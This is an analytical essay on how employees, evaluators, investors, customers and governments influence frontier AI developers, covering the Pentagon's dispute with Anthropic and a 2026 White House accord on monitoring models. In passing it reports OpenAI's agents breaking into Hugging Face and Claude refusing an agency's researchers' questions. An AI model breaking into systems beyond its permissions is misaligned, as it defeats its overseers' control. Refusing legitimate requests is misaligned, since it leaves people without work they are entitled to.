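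An evaluator that depends on a company's invitations also has reason to phrase its criticism gently. Even if every evaluator is honest, the company can invite back those whose reports were mildest, and the published results will gradually look better. Both sides can guard against this by agreeing on terms before the tests begin. The contract should specify which version of the model the evaluator will receive, how long it will have and when it may publish. A company may reasonably ask the evaluator to remove details that would help an attacker, but the evaluator should be free to disclose that it removed something and whether its conclusion changed.

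### What employees can and can't do

Brookings' *Researchers United*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that outsiders pay too much attention to chief executives. It quotes a technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people knew how to build a leading model, though it adds that the number has grown. Some earn $5 million a year or more. Such researchers are hard to replace, so they can press their employers for better testing or refuse to work on a project.

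The commentary also says that employees' power is limited, because leaders control the budgets for training models, a single employee may be unable to stop a release, and others will replace those who resign. It suggests that employees could seek a board representative or a works council, which managers must consult.

The 2023 letter, one of the author's examples, shows that employees had this power but not that they will use it for safety. They used it to overrule the board whose legal purpose was to put the mission first. Some thought the board had treated Altman unfairly, some feared for OpenAI's survival, and many stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis endangered. The letter doesn't show how many signed for each reason.

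It also had unusual force because it named an act, a demand and an alternative employer. An open letter about the speed of AI development, such as "Pacing the Frontier" of July 2026, shows outsiders what some employees think, but executives can wait it out unless the signatories are ready to withhold something. The effect of "Pacing the Frontier" is hard to isolate because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month, and companies may have made any later promises more in response to the break-in than to the letter.

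Competing developers rarely make demands together, but their employees can sign the same letter, which proved useful in the dispute over military AI.

### Investors and large customers

Investors reach the chief executive and board directly, and they can withhold money that a developer needs for its next model. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board when Sam Altman was dismissed in 2023. Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* that within days Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was signalling that Microsoft would play a bigger part in OpenAI's governance.

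Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI asked him about possible new directors, and that he objected to two of them, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their links to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had led the Gates Foundation, and she later joined the board. Nadella said the board could have ignored him. But it had just seen what Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff, so his opinions carried weight even though he had no formal say.

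Nadella was protecting Microsoft's commercial interests, and there is no sign that he made safety a condition. An investor could do so, for example by releasing money only after an agreed test, but a developer with several willing investors can choose the least demanding. Suppliers also lose influence when a developer has alternatives. OpenAI is now allowed to offer its products through any cloud company, so a threat from Microsoft to withhold its computers would be less effective.

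Large customers have a similar choice between buying, not buying and asking for different terms. The largest customer of all tried to go further.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic was supplying its Claude models to the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The department wanted permission for every lawful use. Anthropic refused and publicly explained why.

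On 3 March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, barred Anthropic from the department's supply chain under two laws. The department could then order its contractors to stop using Claude on department work. Losing one contract would have mattered little to a company of Anthropic's size, but many of its business customers were also military contractors.

The government could turn to other suppliers. Employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which argued that the department was counting on each company to fear that the others would give in. They asked their leaders to refuse the same uses that Anthropic had refused. The letter was meant to counter this wedge strategy by letting each company's staff know where the others stood. OpenAI still reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the first announcement against Anthropic. OpenAI said the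 agreement contained similar limits, though critics doubted that its wording would enforce them.

The government had a serious case. Elected officials, unlike suppliers, answer to voters for military operations. If a company can decide which lawful operations its product supports, commanders must also plan around the company's judgement. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises evidence in court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. Officials feared that people could die if a model started refusing requests during combat.

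Anthropic won the first ruling in August, when a federal judge in California found that one of the two designations was "unlawful retaliation" and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but the Pentagon could not use its disagreement with Anthropic to cut the company off from unrelated business.

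On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers a risk from "any person", while the first refers to an "adversary", so the court did not require proof that Anthropic meant harm. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's training alone could constrain operations, even if Anthropic could not access the model after delivery. The majority found that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

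Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises this reasoning. Anthropic had later resolved the refusals that the court cited, and the government continued to use a version of Claude after designating Anthropic a risk. The law firm asks whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off a government customer for unpaid bills would also be a supply chain risk. By mid-November Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, and the California injunction against the first designation was still in force.

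The pressure hurt Anthropic but didn't get the department the permission it wanted. One reason may be that the department had no ally inside the company. No group there publicly argued for accepting the terms, and a founder who gave way would have had to face staff who joined partly because of Anthropic's stated principles. OpenAI's agreement helped the department more, because it provided a supplier that was willing to negotiate and made Anthropic's refusal less of a problem.

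### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court's ruling, the White House signed a one-page accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company. This time the government asked all six companies for the same changes in how they are run.

The accord has four layers. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour and have an internal team check whether the monitoring works. An outside auditor examines both, and an independent committee of the board reviews the auditor's reports and makes sure managers fix any problems. On paper, this covers three of the powers described at the start, because the internal team has to carry out the controls, the auditor provides information, and the committee can make decisions.

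Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that some commentators question how strict and clear its controls are. President Trump called it "morally binding". A company could still get into legal trouble if it falsely told customers that it was following the accord. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, is already investigating several leading developers.

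Two months later, the main commitments were not yet due. Officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced how it will introduce the controls. Minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, so they could miss that date without breaking the commitment.

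The dates are progress because anyone can now check whether a company has met them. But each company hires and presumably pays its own auditor. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and the law limits it with licensing, detailed standards and penalties. AI auditors don't yet face many such rules. OpenAI could probably use its existing safety committee, so the fourth layer may change less there than at a company without one.

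### Risks for people on the inside

Toner's experience at OpenAI shows how an insider can lose trust. In October 2023 she published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. He found this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed her departure from the board with Altman and at one point supported it, weeks before he and Toner voted to dismiss Altman. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about her past association with a charitable funder and its connections to people at Anthropic. None of this proved that she was acting for anyone else, but it let her opponents discuss her loyalties instead of her arguments.

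A safety researcher has less protection than a director. Public praise from an outside group can harm her, as it could have harmed Tarasenko, because her managers may stop inviting her to the meetings where they decide on releases. She would keep her job and title, but the outside group would lose the access that made her useful to it.

Companies can also introduce outsiders to sympathetic staff without giving those staff any influence. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of very advanced AI. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and said it had been struggling for computing power. An outsider who met the team would have found people who sincerely shared his concerns, but he would have learned more about their influence by asking how much computing power they had received that month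 and whether anyone had ever postponed a launch at their request.

The last danger is exposing the company's legitimate secrets. A document about a weakness in a model may help attackers, and a stolen model could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor or a foreign government. Developers will share less with everyone after a serious leak. Outside parties rarely need such material. They can usually learn who can halt a release, or when an evaluator received access, without it.

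### What the law allows

Since January 2026, California law has protected some employees of the largest developers when they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They may report it to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a person inside the company with power to investigate. These developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

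The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. A salesperson who learns of the same danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegal conduct. A dangerous decision may not be illegal. Neither statute makes it safe to send documents to a campaign group or a friendly evaluator. If an employee approaches an outside party, that party should tell her to see her own lawyer before she sends anything.

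Confidentiality agreements can't lawfully stop every report, because federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation. But the threat of losing money can still silence people. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, under threat of losing their vested shares, which for many were worth years of salary. The company dropped these terms after journalists reported them. That reform depended on former employees who were willing to talk and outsiders who could publish what they said.

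Competition law limits what developers can do together. They can generally share methods for testing models, and each can decide alone to delay a release. If they agree to delay at the same time, or to refuse a customer the same terms, they risk being accused of restraining trade. The leaders of Google and OpenAI would therefore have needed legal advice before doing what "We Will Not Be Divided" asked, even if they agreed with it. A government can reduce this risk by setting the rule itself, but the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that large companies may use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that keep out competitors.

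### Combining cooperation and pressure

After November 2023, AI safety advocates argued about whether they had been too friendly to developers. Outsiders who cooperate with a company get information and occasionally a quick fix, but the company can end the cooperation at any time. Outsiders the company dislikes can still pressure it, but they often don't know enough to ask for the right thing.

Employees and regulators can make up for each other's weaknesses. An employee can explain, without disclosing secrets, that a three-day test is too short or that evaluators need a version of the model without its safeguards. A regulator can then require the change of every developer without revealing who suggested it. This strengthens the employee's position, because she can tell her managers that competitors face the same requirement. Similarly, anyone inside OpenAI who wanted the non-profit to keep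 control could point to the attorneys general, who had the power to sue.

Pressure does less good when it falls on the company as a whole and gives insiders nothing useful to do. A demand that a developer shut down gives a safety researcher there nothing to propose to her colleagues, and it may make them think that all critics want a shutdown. Critics who believe the whole business is too dangerous still have good reason to make that demand, because asking only for longer tests would misrepresent their view, and radical demands sometimes make moderate proposals easier to accept. But they should not expect much help from people who have chosen to work there.

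Who applies the pressure matters too. Musk's complaint that OpenAI had lost its mission resembled concerns some former staff had expressed, but anyone at OpenAI who agreed with him could look like a supporter of a rival. The Anthropic merger might have put people with a strong interest in safety in charge of OpenAI, but employees who already feared for their company had little reason to welcome a competitor's managers.

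Outsiders who cooperate with a developer put less pressure on it when they start to treat access as an achievement in itself. An evaluator that has spent a year building a relationship with a safety team could damage that relationship by criticising the developer, and the safety team may sincerely ask it to be patient. Organisations can divide the work, so that some test models in confidence and others remain free to criticise what the companies publish. The critics shouldn't rely on money from the developers, and the evaluators should say openly what they have agreed not to discuss.

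The accord offers an early chance to try this. Before the companies choose their auditors, safety staff could tell officials what an auditor would need to see, and investors could ask the board who will pick the auditor and whether the auditor can interview employees without their managers present. Outsiders without any access could publish the two deadlines and check whether companies meet them, since a company that has hired a capable auditor by 31 December has no reason to hide it.
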